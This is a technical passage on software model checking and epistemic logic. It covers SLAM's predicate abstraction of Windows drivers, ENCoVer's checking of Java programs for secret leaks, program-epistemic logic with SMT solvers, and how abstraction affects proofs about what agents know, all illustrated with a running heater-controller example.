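The C code has no variable for the temperature, so we first wrap the program in code that declares one, t. In this added code, `wait_for_next_cycle()` sets t to any value from 5 to 30, and `read_sensor()` returns t − 1, t or t + 1. The two heater commands set or clear a variable `on`. After these commands, we add a test that jumps to an error location if `on` is 1 and t is above 18. We then ask whether the program can ever reach that location.

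SLAM then applies predicate abstraction, as NASA's group did to the Remote Agent's event counters. The natural predicates to start with are the conditions in the requirement, "heater on" and "t ≤ 18". The control flow stays the same, but a test that no predicate describes, such as `if (low)`, can go either way.

The middle column of the table gives this first model. The right-hand column gives the model after refinement.

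| Statement | With "heater on" and "t ≤ 18" | After adding "low" and "r < 18" |
|---|---|---|
| `wait_for_next_cycle()` | "t ≤ 18" becomes true or false | the same |
| `r = read_sensor()` | no effect | if "t ≤ 18" is false, "r < 18" becomes false; otherwise it becomes true or false |
| `low = (r < 18)` | no effect | "low" takes the value of "r < 18" |
| `if (low)` | either branch | the branch that "low" determines |
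| `heater_on()` | "heater on" becomes true | the same |
| `heater_off()` | "heater on" becomes false | the same |
| `r = 0` | no effect | "r < 18" becomes true |

The procedure then runs as follows.

1. The checker searches the first model and finds a path to the error. The wait makes "t ≤ 18" false, the free choice at `if (low)` leads to `heater_on()`, and the heater is on in a room at 19 degrees or more.
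2. The tool tests whether the C program can follow that path. It collects the conditions that the path imposes on the actual variables. From the first step, t ≥ 19. The sensor errs by at most one degree, so r ≥ 18. The assignment then gives `low` the value 0. But the path enters the branch for which `low` must be 1.
3. These conditions contradict one another, so no temperature and no sensor error could produce the path. The alarm is false.
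4. The tool extracts new predicates from the contradiction. Here it needs "low" and "r < 18", which connect the branch to the reading and the reading to the temperature.
5. The checker searches the refined model. If "t ≤ 18" is false, the sensor step makes "r < 18" false, the next step makes "low" false, and the program turns the heater off. If "t ≤ 18" is true, there is nothing to violate. The error location is out of reach.

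The model needs both new predicates. With "r < 18" alone, the branch would remain a free choice. With "low" alone, the model would not include the reading, so "low" could become true at any temperature. A tool that added only one of them would get another false alarm and have to repeat the loop.

The refined model is an over-approximation, so the requirement also holds for the program together with the code we put around it. At each program point the model distinguishes at most 16 combinations of truth values, however many values a C integer can take. The proof also implies that a controller with `low` = 1 just after the command knows that t ≤ 18, because the heater is on at that point exactly when `low` is 1.

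If we check t ≤ 17 instead, the conditions on the path to the error become t ≥ 18, r ≥ t − 1 and r < 18. These have a solution, t = 18 and r = 17, so the tool reports a real error.

Visser and colleagues used a test that takes less computation to detect false alarms in abstract Java programs. A path that involves no free choices in the abstract program is also a path of the original, so an error on it is real. JPF can first search only these paths. The test would never apply to the heater model, because every path in it begins with a free choice of temperature.

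### SLAM and Windows device drivers

Microsoft used SLAM mainly to check device drivers, the programs that let Windows operate a printer, a disk or a network card. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM*, a retrospective by SLAM's developers, describes the typical requirement as a rule for using the functions that Windows provides. For example, a driver must strictly alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. SLAM adds code to the driver to check that it follows the rule, much as we added a test to the heater program.

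In the retrospective's example, a driver acquires a lock only if x > 0 and later releases it only if x > 0. The first model omits x, so it allows a path that releases the lock without acquiring it. SLAM finds that this path would require x to be both positive and not positive, adds the predicate "x > 0" and proves that the driver follows the locking rule. Drivers suit the method because most such rules depend on control flow and very few facts about data.

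The loop may never end, because a C program can have infinitely many states. Each round removes the false alarm that prompted it, but the next model may contain another. In practice, SLAM reached a definite result in over 96 per cent of checks on large classes of drivers. Checking 80 rules on 100 drivers, a total of 8,000 checks, took about 30 hours on an eight-core machine. The largest driver had about 30,000 lines, and the developers stopped any check that ran longer than 20 minutes.

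Microsoft built SLAM into a product, Static Driver Verifier, which required a driver's author to supply only the script that builds the driver. During the development of Windows 7, it found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers, although Microsoft ran it after all its other tools. The share of reported defects that were real was 90 per cent for the older of two driver frameworks and 98 per cent for the newer one. These figures come from the tool's developers, who have no reliable data on drivers from other companies.

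The product was automatic for the driver's author because Microsoft's staff had already written and debugged the rules. A senior manager remarked early on, "It takes a Ph.D. to develop API rules." (An API is the set of functions that one program offers to others.) This changed with practice. Verification experts wrote only 60 of the more than 210 rules in the 2009 version, and other engineers and interns wrote or revised the rest. The effort was worthwhile because thousands of drivers have to follow the same rules, whereas rules for an agent with its own requirements can't be reused so widely.

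### The environment model

Someone also has to describe the program's environment. A driver is an incomplete program because Windows calls its functions and the driver calls Windows functions. The SLAM team therefore wrote a harness, a main program that calls the driver's functions in any order the rule allows for. The team also wrote stubs, simplified stand-ins for the Windows functions. A stub typically ignores how the real function works and nondeterministically returns success or failure.

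Ideally, a stub allows everything the real function can do, but the developers could not always achieve this. Where a Windows function creates an object in memory, the stub returns one of a small set of objects prepared by the harness. An error that needs more objects than the harness provides will not appear. In such cases, the abstraction of the C code may be a strict over-approximation even though the complete model is not.

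A quarter of the PathStar model was handwritten. Most of that quarter consisted of six kinds of test driver, which described what local and remote telephone subscribers and neighbouring switches might do. The JPF group took a similar approach. The Java programs they checked had to be complete, and special method calls marked where the environment could behave in several ways.

An environment model can allow too many behaviours or too few. In the heater program, the result depends on the line that makes `read_sensor()` return t − 1, t or t + 1. If we know nothing about the sensor and let the stub return any integer, the path with t = 25 and r = 10 becomes possible. The tool then reports an error that refinement cannot remove, because the code really can behave this way in that environment. If we instead forget about sensor errors and let the stub return exactly t, the tool will prove that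 the heater is on only at 17 degrees or below, which is false of the real heater.

The same line determines what the controller knows. With the unrestricted stub, a low reading is compatible with any temperature, so the controller knows only that t is between 5 and 30. With the exact stub, it knows that t ≤ 17. Nothing in the program text or the states of its variables distinguishes these cases from the correct one. A tool can extract the controller's transitions from C, but a person who understands the sensor has to specify how r relates to the room temperature.

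Researchers have built tools that generate part of an environment. If the environment allows too many behaviors, the search becomes intractable and produces false alarms. If it allows too few, the search misses errors.

### Heap, threads, libraries and tool support

SLAM's developers list other limits that apply in some form to all of these tools. SLAM cannot handle programs with hundreds of thousands of lines. It treats pointers soundly, but in practice it cannot prove requirements that depend on the shape of data structures on the heap, the area of memory where a program creates objects as it runs. For example, if an agent stores its plans in a linked list, it is hard to prove that the list never contains two conflicting plans, because a fixed set of predicates about named variables cannot easily describe a list of any length.

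SLAM also handles only sequential programs, so it cannot find faults such as the Remote Agent's deadlock. Other researchers extended it to concurrent programs in which control passes between threads a limited number of times. Spin and JPF explore the orderings of threads directly, but the number of orderings grows so quickly that Visser and colleagues doubted whether Java programs would be tractable without reductions. Using reductions cut some of their runs from hours to minutes.

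Libraries are a problem for each design. AX needs a rule for every library call that matters, and SLAM needs a stub. JPF can run a library from its bytecode alone, but according to the slides *JAVA Model Checking*, it handles all of Java except native code, which consists of machine instructions instead of bytecode. Java programs normally access files, networks and devices through native code, so an agent's sensors and actuators are likely to need their own models.

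Several of these tools did not last. Kansas State University's pages describe version 0.3 of Bandera and announce a more robust successor for summer 2005. Bandera's slicer continued as part of a separate toolkit, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Slicing* reports experiments in which slicing was valuable for reducing models of concurrent Java programs.

Static Driver Verifier was the most widely used of these tools, but Microsoft no longer supports it and has left it out of the driver kit for Windows 11 version 24H2, according to the company's *Static Driver Verifier Concepts*. Developers can still run it with a kit from October 2023. Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement* directs them to CodeQL, which lets engineers query source code as a database. A CodeQL query can find suspicious patterns in a driver, but it does not build a finite-state model and search all its reachable states,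 so it provides no transition system on which to interpret a formula about knowledge.

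## Knowledge computed from program code: ENCoVer and program-epistemic logic

The tools that extract models from C and Java give a program's reachable states but do not specify which part of each state an agent can access. Three lines of research have added this information and computed statements about knowledge from code that declares no beliefs. The first checks Java programs for leaks of secrets, the second translates questions about knowledge into formulas of ordinary logic and arithmetic, and the third compiles a language for distributed systems into the input of MCMAS, a model checker for interpreted systems. None of them has an operator for desires or intentions.

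### What an outsider can learn from a Java program

*ENCOVER* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2012) presents a tool that checks whether a Java program leaks its secret inputs. The usual requirement, noninterference, is that two runs with the same public inputs produce the same public outputs even if their secret inputs differ. ENCoVer treats this as a requirement on what an observer knows. The observer has read the program and remembers every output it sees, so its local state is the sequence of outputs so far. It knows a statement if that statement is true at every point, in every run, where the program has produced exactly that sequence. These statements concern only the initial values of variables, because the secrets are inputs.

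Write Kφ for "the observer knows φ" and Lφ for ¬K¬φ, "the observer considers φ possible". A program with a single secret input h and no public inputs keeps h secret if the following holds at every moment of every run:

∀u. L(h = u)

Whatever the observer has seen, each value u that h could have had is still possible. If there is also a public input l, the observer knows its value v, and the requirement becomes ∀v. (l = v → ∀u. L(l = v ∧ h = u)).

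Few useful programs meet such a strict standard. A password check, for instance, has to reveal whether the guess was right. The user can therefore specify a condition that the program may disclose, which is called declassification. The formula then requires only that the observer cannot tell apart secrets that agree on this condition.

Balliu and colleagues illustrate the method with a short program that looks more dangerous than it is. In Java-like notation:

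```java
int i = 0;
if (secret < 0) secret = 0;
if (secret > max) secret = max;
while (i < secret) out(i++);
while (secret < max) out(secret++);
```

With `max` = 2, the program outputs 0 and then 1 for every secret. The secret determines only which loop produces each number. Most methods for checking noninterference, particularly type systems, reject any contact between secret and public data, so they would raise a false alarm here.

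### From Java bytecode to a formula without K

ENCoVer extends Java PathFinder, the virtual machine that can store and restore a program's state. It works in four steps.

1. An existing extension, Symbolic PathFinder, runs the program on a concrete input and at the same time on a symbol that stands for any input. This combination is called concolic testing. Along the way it collects the path condition, which is everything the input must satisfy for the program to take these branches. A solver then finds an input for a path not yet tried, until none is left.
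2. Whenever the program outputs something the observer can see, ENCoVer adds a node to a tree. The node holds the path condition and the output, written as an expression in the original inputs. All other steps disappear.
3. ENCoVer turns the tree into a formula that is true exactly when there is a leak.
4. Z3, an SMT solver, looks for values that make the formula true. (SMT solvers decide whether formulas that combine logic with arithmetic or similar theories have a solution.)

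For the two-loop program the tree has nine nodes on five paths:

| Path condition | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|
| secret < 0 | 0 | 1 |
| secret = 0 | secret | secret + 1 |
| secret = 1 | 0 | secret |
| secret = 2 | 0 | 1 |
| secret > 2 | 0 | 1 |

Let Pcₙ be the path condition of node n and Oₙ the sequence of outputs up to and including it. For a program without public inputs, the formula for a leak is:

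∃h ∃h′. ⋁ₙ ( Pcₙ(h) ∧ ⋀ₘ ¬( Pcₘ(h′) ∧ Oₙ(h) = Oₘ(h′) ) )

In words, some secret h leads to a node n, and some other secret h′ leads to no node with the same outputs. An observer who has seen the outputs of n can then rule out h′. Any such pair that Z3 finds is a counterexample. In the two-loop program, every row of the table has the outputs 0, 1, so there is no such pair and the secret is safe. A program that returns the sign of h fails the check, for example with h = 5 and h′ = −3.

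ENCoVer removes the knowledge operator K from the formula. K ranges over all moments that look alike to the observer, and because the tree is finite, ENCoVer can list these moments node by node. The resulting formula contains only "there exists" quantifiers, which suits SMT solvers. This works for secrecy and declassification but not for every formula about knowledge. Balliu and colleagues prove that the answer is exact for the bounded program they explore, provided ENCoVer has explored every path, because a missing run might have been the one that kept another secret possible.

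ENCoVer can also write the tree as a model for MCMAS, with one agent that runs the program and an attacker that copies each output into a variable of its own. Checking with MCMAS was much slower than with Z3, even though the integers ranged only from −50 to 50. For a version of the two-loop program with 30 outputs, Z3 took 132 seconds and MCMAS took 488. The running time of MCMAS rose steeply with the number of values an input could take, whereas Z3 handles the inputs symbolically.

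### The tax-records case study

The main test was a 267-line Java program in which taxpayers query what they owe, pay, and may give part of the payment to a charity. A tax checker verifies each payment. Once all records are settled, the charity learns the total donated. A taxpayer should learn nothing about other taxpayers, the charity should learn only the total, and the checker should learn only whether a payment was sufficient and, if so, by how much it exceeded the amount due.

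In the simplest scenario, one taxpayer, Alice, pays exactly what she owes. In another, she makes a first payment with a donation and later pays any shortfall. The last scenario adds a second taxpayer, who represents everybody else. The tax rate is either fixed or rises with each income bracket, in which case the program computes the tax in a loop.

| Scenario | Observer | Tax | Result | Total time |
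|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice, exact payment | Alice | rising | no leak | 3.3 s |
| Alice, first payment and shortfall | charity | fixed | leak | 2.3 s |
| Alice, first payment and shortfall | tax checker | rising | only permitted disclosure | 128.9 s |
| Alice and the others | charity | fixed | only permitted disclosure | 6.5 s |
| Alice and the others | Alice | rising | none, Z3 ran out of memory | 2,541 s |
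| Alice and the others | charity | rising | none, ENCoVer ran out of memory | – |

If Alice is the only donor, the charity learns her donation from the total, which is a real but harmless leak. The program passes if there are two donors and disclosing the sum is permitted.

The fixed-rate results for the tax checker show how exact the policies have to be. The checker's method returns −1 if the payment falls short and the amount overpaid otherwise. When the policy allowed the checker to learn only whether the payment fell short, ENCoVer reported a leak, because the amount overpaid reveals more than that. The program passed when the policy allowed disclosure of exactly what the method returns.

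Loops account for most of the computation. With two taxpayers and the rising tax, Java PathFinder took about 42 minutes to extract the tree for Alice, and then Z3 could not solve the formula. Two other cases failed earlier, while ENCoVer was still building the formula. Balliu and colleagues blame the many identical subformulas and expect that sharing them would help.

The automatic analysis required a good deal of manual work. The tax program waits for its users to act, so someone had to write another program to simulate the taxpayers. For each check, the tool's user specified which inputs the observer knows at the start, which are secret, and which method calls the observer can see. The tool could not at first distinguish what Alice sees from what the other taxpayer sees, because both use the same methods. Balliu and colleagues therefore inserted calls to an empty method, `obs`, that takes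 the taxpayer's name and the value shown to that person. For the progressive tax, they also had to rewrite the policy by hand, replacing a sum over income slices with a closed formula.

### How much of Java ENCoVer covers

Because ENCoVer runs bytecode, it accepts ordinary classes, method calls and recursion, but the program must read all its inputs at the start, and every run must end after a bounded number of steps. Observed values and conditions must be integer expressions, and the version of Z3 available then did not handle nonlinear arithmetic. Symbolic PathFinder lacked some native libraries, including those for files and networks, and loosely synchronized threads could produce too many states. Some interactive programs can be rewritten so that a variable read at the start replaces each later input, but Balliu and colleagues claim this only for deterministic programs.

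The heater controller breaks both main rules because its loop never ends and it reads the sensor in every cycle. A single cycle rewritten in Java would fit, with the temperature t and the sensor's error e as inputs and the heater command as output. Its tree has two nodes, "on" with the path condition t + e < 18 and "off" with t + e ≥ 18. If t and e are secret, ENCoVer should report a leak, because anyone who sees "on" can rule out a room at 25 degrees. If the policy allows disclosing whether the reading was below 18, the program should pass.

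An observer who sees "on" knows that t ≤ 18, which is also what the controller knows after it has discarded the reading. But the analysis treats only the observer watching the heater as an agent, not the controller. To study the controller's knowledge, a user could make the program output r and `low` as it sets them, so that the observer sees what the controller sees. The observer would still remember every earlier value, so this gives the controller's knowledge under perfect recall.

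### Program-epistemic logic

Gorogiannis, Raimondi and Boureanu took a different approach in 2017, using a logic whose formulas contain programs. *Automatically Verifying Expressive Epistemic Properties of Programs* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues) reports that the 2017 method could express that an agent knows something after a program has run, but not that it knows beforehand what the program will bring about. *Program Semantics and a Verification Technique for Knowledge-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2022) adds that someone had to work out by hand the strongest postcondition, a formula for all the states the program can end in. The later versions automate the translation. *An SMT-based Approach to the Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs* (Belardinelli, Boureanu and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account.

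In the 2024 version every variable carries a label with the group of agents that can observe it. The programming language has five constructs:

- φ? lets the program continue only if φ is true, and φ may itself mention knowledge.
- x := e assigns the value of the expression e to x.
- new k · P creates a variable k with an arbitrary value and then runs P.
- P ; Q runs P and then Q.
- P ⊔ Q runs either P or Q.

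The statement "if φ then P else Q" abbreviates (φ? ; P) ⊔ (¬φ? ; Q). Formulas combine arithmetic conditions, "and", "not" and "for all" with three operators. Kₐα means that agent a knows α, □ₚα means that α holds whenever the program P has ended, and [β]α means that α holds after a true public announcement of β.

The order of K and □ matters. Suppose an agent can see x but not the truth value y, and the program P is x := y. The formula □ₚKₐ(x is true) holds in every state where y is true, because the agent sees x after the assignment. Kₐ□ₚ(x is true) holds in no state, because the agent cannot tell what y is before the assignment. Belardinelli and colleagues tested their tool on both formulas, and it gave the expected answers.

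### One translation, step by step

The translation, τ, takes a formula about knowledge and a context φ, an ordinary formula that describes all the states possible at that point. Its central clause is:

τ(φ, Kₐα) = ∀n. (φ → τ(φ, α))

Here n stands for the variables in φ and α that agent a cannot observe. The agent knows α if α is true for every combination of hidden values that fits the context, while the observed variables keep their current values. This is the definition of knowledge by sameness of local state, written with an ordinary quantifier.

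Suppose the heater controller observes r and `low`, the temperature t is hidden, and the program has not yet discarded the reading. The context is then 5 ≤ t ≤ 30, t − 1 ≤ r ≤ t + 1, and `low` = 1 exactly if r < 18. "The controller knows that 14 ≤ t ≤ 16" becomes "for all t, if the context holds, then 14 ≤ t ≤ 16". This formula is true when r = 15 and `low` = 1. If the bound is changed to 14 ≤ t ≤ 15, the formula is false, and an SMT solver would return t = 16 as the counterexample.

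When a formula says that α holds after a program P runs, the translation first computes the weakest precondition, the condition that must hold before P so that α holds afterwards. Belardinelli and colleagues use the example program x := h, where h is 0 or 1. Agent A can observe x but not h, and the question is whether A knows that h = 0 after the program runs.

1. The rule for assignments introduces a new variable k with the same observers as x, and publicly announces that k = h. The formula □ₚK_A(h = 0) becomes ∀k. [k = h] K_A(h = 0).
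2. The announcement restricts the context to states in which k = h. What remains is ∀k. (k = h → τ(k = h, K_A(h = 0))).
3. The clause for K quantifies over h, which A cannot see. With h′ as the name for the quantified copy, the result is ∀k. (k = h → ∀h′. (k = h′ → h′ = 0)).
4. Since k equals h, the only h′ that fits is h itself, and the formula reduces to h = 0.

So after the assignment, A knows that h = 0 exactly when h is in fact 0. If an agent B cannot see x, k is also hidden from B, so step 3 quantifies over k too. The combination k = h′ = 1 then fits the context, so B never learns that h = 0.

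The usual rule for assignments in program verification would not detect the leak. It replaces x with h in the formula K_A(h = 0), but x does not occur there, so the formula stays the same and A appears to learn nothing. Belardinelli and colleagues need the announcement because A learns by combining the value of x with the program text, which shows where that value came from.

### What the agents remember and which branches they see

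The rule for assignments also determines how much an agent remembers. In the 2024 semantics, each assignment stores the variable's old value in a new variable with the same observers, so agents have perfect recall of the values they have seen. The 2023 version does not store old values, so it gives the observational reading. After the heater program discards a reading of 15, the controller knows that 14 ≤ t ≤ 16 in the 2024 version but only that t ≤ 18 in the 2023 version.

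Neither version lists the program counter among the variables. But □ₚ refers to the moment when P ends, and the agent considers only final states of P possible. The agent therefore knows that the program has finished, as if the counter were part of its local state.

In the 2024 semantics, P ⊔ Q records in a variable visible to all agents whether P or Q ran. An "if" abbreviates such a choice, so every agent learns the outcome of every test, even an agent that observes no program variables. One of ENCoVer's test programs returns h if h = 0 and otherwise returns 0. The result is always 0, and ENCoVer correctly finds that the program discloses nothing. Written with "if" in the 2024 language, the same program reveals to every agent whether h is 0. The two-loop program, with its loops unrolled, would also reveal its secret.

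Anyone encoding existing code in this language therefore has to either replace tests on secret data with expressions or accept agents that know too much. In the 2017 and 2023 logics, by contrast, agents cannot see which branch ran and do not remember old values. Belardinelli and colleagues name a semantics between these two approaches as future work.

### Benchmarks with one-line programs

The standard test is the dining cryptographers protocol. Several cryptographers have had dinner, and either one of them or their employer has paid. They want to find out whether one of them paid without revealing who. Each pair of neighbours tosses a coin that only they can see. Each cryptographer then announces the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two coins she can see and whether she paid. The XOR of all the announcements is true exactly if a cryptographer paid, because each coin enters it twice and cancels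 out.

In the model the protocol is a single assignment, x := the XOR of all announcements. With Z3 and a limit of 600 seconds, the 2024 manuscript by Belardinelli and colleagues reports these times:

| Cryptographers | Anonymity of the payer | After the program, she knows that x is true exactly if a cryptographer paid | Before the program, she knows that this will be so |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 s | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
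| 50 | 31 s | 0.05 s | 0.03 s |
| 100 | over 600 s | 0.15 s | 0.07 s |
| 200 | over 600 s | 1.27 s | 0.30 s |

The anonymity formula says that a cryptographer who has not paid either knows that nobody at the table paid or does not know of any particular colleague that he paid. It has a separate K operator for each colleague, and the time needed to check it grows quickly with the number of cryptographers. The 2017 method, which Belardinelli and colleagues reimplemented for the comparison, took 4.86 seconds on this formula with 10 cryptographers and exceeded the limit with 50. On simpler formulas it was about as fast as the new method, but it cannot express the formula in the last column.

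Results from the 2023 logic were weaker. On a version of the anonymity formula with 5 cryptographers, Belardinelli and colleagues report that their tool took 0.07 seconds and MCMAS took 0.17. With 10 cryptographers, their tool took 70 seconds and MCMAS took 0.18. This was partly because the library between the translator and the solver could not handle alternating quantifiers, so the tool expanded every "for all" into a list of cases.

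Other examples use several agents who reason about one another. In the Cheryl's birthday puzzle, Albert knows the month and Bernard knows the day, and each announces what he does or doesn't know about the date. The translator took 0.10 seconds to produce the first-order formula. Z3 found the date in 1.28 seconds, and another solver, CVC5, found it in 0.60 seconds. In a simplified version of the card game Pit, formulas about what players learn when they swap cards took less than 0.2 seconds each.

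These figures show that SMT solvers can answer some hard questions about knowledge, but they provide little evidence about source code. The language has no loops, procedures, arrays or pointers, and the user enters programs as Haskell files. The 2017 work included approximations for loops, though without a case study. To analyse a C program this way, someone would have to translate a loop-free fragment by hand, as the Remote Agent's modellers had to do with Lisp.

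### Objects as agents: from ABS to MCMAS

In program-epistemic logic the user decides which agents exist, whereas Griesmayer and Lomuscio, in *Model Checking Distributed Systems against Temporal-Epistemic Specifications*, take the agents from the program's structure. Their compiler translates programs written in a subset of ABS, an executable, object-oriented language for modelling distributed systems, into models for MCMAS.

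An ABS object can call another object's method without waiting for the result. The call returns a future, a placeholder from which the caller can later read the result. Messages can arrive out of order, and each object may have several unfinished processes but runs only one at a time. An object can read another's variables only by calling its methods.

The compiler turns each object into an agent. The agent's local state has a fixed number of process slots, a status showing which one is running, and a field for communication. Each slot holds one process's variables and a pointer to its next statement, so here the program counter does belong to the local state. A buffer in the environment stores messages in transit. A method call takes four steps: the caller sends the call to the buffer, the buffer delivers it, the called object sends back its result, and the caller collects the result. Until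 that last step, the caller's state does not record whether the called object has begun work.

MCMAS can then check formulas that combine CTL with knowledge. Griesmayer and Lomuscio apply the method to AODV, a protocol that nodes in an ad hoc network use to find routes for messages. A node stores a route when it receives a message from a neighbour. An engineer could ask whether a node that has stored a route always knows that the destination was reachable when the route was set up. This question is about what a component of the program knows, whereas ENCoVer's results are about what an outsider knows.

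To keep the model finite, the compiler allows only Booleans, enumerations and bounded integers as data types. It limits the number of waiting messages and processes, which also limits recursion, and the program must create all its objects at the start. Other researchers had model-checked larger AODV networks, but they had written their models by hand. ABS resembles Java in its classes, methods and control flow, but it is a modelling language, so a Java system would first need an ABS version.

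### Who decides what an agent can observe

Each method needs a rule for the agent's local state, and the rules come from different places.

| | ENCoVer | Program-epistemic logic, 2024 | ABS to MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose knowledge | an outside observer's | that of any agent the user names | that of each object in the program |
| Local state | all outputs seen so far | present and past values of observed variables, and the branches taken | the object's own variables and the next statement of each process |
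| Source of the rule | the user's configuration, sometimes with calls added to the code | the user's labels on variables | the boundaries between objects |

A mistake in the choice of observables produces a correct answer to the wrong question. In the dining cryptographers protocol, everyone hears each announcement, but in the model of Belardinelli and colleagues the agents see only their own coins, whether they themselves paid, and x, the XOR of all the announcements. Since x depends only on whether somebody paid, it cannot identify the payer. The anonymity check therefore doesn't test whether the separate announcements would identify the payer. The protocol is meant to protect the payer even when everyone hears each announcement, but checking this would require a model with one variable for each announcement, visible to all agents.

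ABS avoids some of this freedom because its rules prevent one object from reading another's variables. C has no such rule, so any function can read a global variable, and a function with a suitable pointer can read another function's local variables. A C program's variables may also include some that describe the agent's environment. Checking the heater program with SLAM's method, for example, requires wrapping it in extra code that declares the room temperature t as a C variable. Someone has to specify that t belongs to the room, because an extractor that treated every variable in the resulting file as part of the controller's local state would produce a model in which the controller always knows the exact temperature.

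## What abstraction does to statements about knowledge

An extractor has to simplify a program before a model checker can cover all its states, and the usual guarantee for an over-approximation covers only the program's behaviour. Statements about knowledge need a separate guarantee, because what an agent knows depends on every reachable state in which its local state is the same as it is now. A simplification that adds such states, or merges local states the agent could tell apart, can remove knowledge that the agent has in the program. One that omits states can add knowledge that the agent lacks.

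### Three simplifications of the heater program

The heater program shows all three effects. In each case we look at the end of a cycle with `low` = 1, and the program counter belongs to the controller's local state.

In the version of the program that keeps the reading r, a controller with r = 15 knows that t ≤ 16. If the model drops r after the program sets `low`, the heater switches on and off exactly as before, but the controller can no longer tell apart the states with `low` = 1. In those states it knows only that t ≤ 18, as in the program that discards the reading. If the model drops r before the program computes `low`, nothing connects the flag to the temperature, so `low` can be 1 at any temperature and the controller knows only that t is between 5 and 30.

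Allowing any sensor error leaves the local states unchanged, but the unrestricted sensor stub adds reachable states with `low` = 1 and t above 18, so the controller no longer knows that t ≤ 18.

If the extraction explores only runs with an exact sensor, the controller in the model knows that t ≤ 17, as it does with the exact stub. The real controller does not know this, because the omitted runs include the one where t = 18 and the sensor reads 17.

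The direction of the error determines which results we can trust. The table assumes that φ is a plain fact about the state, such as t ≤ 18, not a statement about knowledge.

| Change to the model | The model shows that the agent knows φ | The model shows that the agent does not know φ |
|---|---|---|
| Adds states or merges the agent's local states | also true of the program | may be false of the program |
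| Omits states | may be false of the program | also true of the program |

### When proofs of knowledge carry over

Cohen, Dam and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction in model checking multi-agent systems*, proved a version of the first row of the table for interpreted systems. Their method divides each agent's local states and actions into classes and treats each class as a single abstract state or action. The abstract agent can take an abstract action in an abstract state if the real agent can take a matching action in at least one of the local states in that class. Changes of local state follow the same rule. The result is also an interpreted system, so a model checker can work on it directly.

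The theorem says that if a formula is true in the abstract system, it is also true in the original. It has two conditions.

1. Every proposition in the formula must have the same truth value in all the global states that the abstraction merges.
2. The formula must belong to ACTLK, the universal fragment of temporal-epistemic logic. Its formulas combine propositions and negated propositions using "and", "or", "on all paths" operators and Kᵢ. Negation may stand only directly in front of a proposition, so "the agent does not know φ" is not in the fragment.

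The proof uses two facts. First, every step of the original system has a counterpart in the abstract one. Second, if an agent has the same local state in two reachable global states, those local states fall into the same class, so the agent can't distinguish the two abstract states either. The abstract K therefore covers at least all the possibilities that the original K covers, so anything true in every possibility under the abstract K is also true in every possibility under the original K.

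Suppose we merge all the heater's readings below 18 into one class and all the others into a second. The formula "always, at the end of a cycle, if `low` = 1 then the controller knows that t ≤ 18" meets both conditions, since its "if" can be rewritten as a negated proposition joined to the rest by "or". It is true in the small model and therefore true of the program. The formula "if r = 15, the controller knows that t ≤ 16" fails the first condition, because r = 15 is true in only some of the merged states.

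Cohen and colleagues use a card game to show how much abstraction can reduce the number of states. Two players get nine cards each from a deck of ten red and ten black cards. Red beats black, and within a colour the higher number wins. The formula to check is that a player with only red cards knows that she will win and knows that her opponent knows it too. The abstraction ignores the numbers on the cards and the players' memory of earlier rounds. The original game has about 3 × 10¹⁸ reachable states. The paper gives a figure of about 5 million for the abstract game, which seems far too high because the two hands always have the same size and the scores add up to the number of rounds played, leaving at most 1,210 combinations.

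The formula is true in the abstract game, so it is true in the original. But another formula, that a player dealt only red cards will eventually know she has won, is true in the original game but not in the abstract one. In the original she remembers every round, while in the abstract game her local state is just her hand, which is empty at the end whether she won or lost.

The second example shows how much data a model needs to answer a question about knowledge. A sender transmits a value over an unreliable channel until an acknowledgement arrives, and the requirement is that the sender then knows that the receiver knows the value. For any chosen value d, the abstraction can merge all the other values into "not d". This leaves the same protocol for a single bit, so one check of the one-bit version covers every possible set of values. Merging all the values into one would make the proposition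 "the value is d" violate the first condition. Requirements on the behaviour of such a protocol often don't mention data, so a model for checking them can drop the values completely.

In both examples, people chose the classes. *Verification of agent knowledge in dynamic access control policies* (2014) adds a refinement loop for safety properties. The method checks formulas from the same fragment on an over-approximation and uses counterexamples to refine the model.

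### Why secrecy needs more

A secrecy requirement specifies what an observer must not know. In the heater model with an unrestricted sensor, the controller does not know that t ≤ 18, but in the program it does. The same error in checking a secrecy requirement would hide a leak. For example, suppose a program outputs 0 if its secret h is negative and 1 otherwise. If the model replaces the test on h with a free choice, either output can occur with any secret, so an observer learns nothing about h in the model, even though the real program reveals its sign.

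A model that omits runs is also unreliable for checking secrecy. Secrecy requires that at every moment of every run, each value of the secret is still possible. The model therefore needs to include every run, since a missing one might contain the leak, and it can't include invented states, since one of them might be the only state that keeps a value possible. ENCoVer explores every path of a bounded program, so its model contains exactly the runs the program can have.

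### A third truth value

A statement can also be undefined in an abstract model, rather than true or false, when the abstraction has merged too many states to decide it. *Abstractions of Multi-Agent Systems* (Enea and Dima, 2007) used this three-valued reading for the temporal logic of knowledge. *Verifying Multi-Agent Systems by Model Checking Three-valued Abstractions* (Lomuscio and Michaliszyn, 2015) added a procedure that builds and refines the abstract model automatically.

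In their semantics a proposition is true in an abstract state if it is true in all the states merged there, false if it is false in all of them, and undefined otherwise. The clause for knowledge is less symmetrical:

- Kᵢφ is true if φ is true in every state that looks the same to agent i.
- Kᵢφ is false if φ is false in the present state.
- In all other cases Kᵢφ is undefined.

In an abstract model, two states may look the same to an agent only because the abstraction merged the agent's local states, so Kᵢφ should not count as false merely because φ is false in a state that looks the same. With the stricter clause, Lomuscio and Michaliszyn can prove that both definite answers, true and false, carry over from the abstract model to the original.

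The method is poorly suited to proving secrecy, because it cannot show that an agent is ignorant of something true. It can show that an agent doesn't know φ only where φ is false, and nobody can know a falsehood anyway. Suppose the heater program has discarded its reading, `low` is 1 and the room is at 12 degrees. The controller doesn't know that t ≤ 17, because a room at 18 degrees would look the same, but the three-valued answer is "undefined", since t ≤ 17 is true. Refining the abstraction doesn't change this, because the clause for knowledge gives the same answer on the full, unabstracted model. The same thing happens in one of the paper's own small examples, where an agent cannot distinguish two states and so does not know a fact that is true in only one of them, yet the three-valued result is "undefined".

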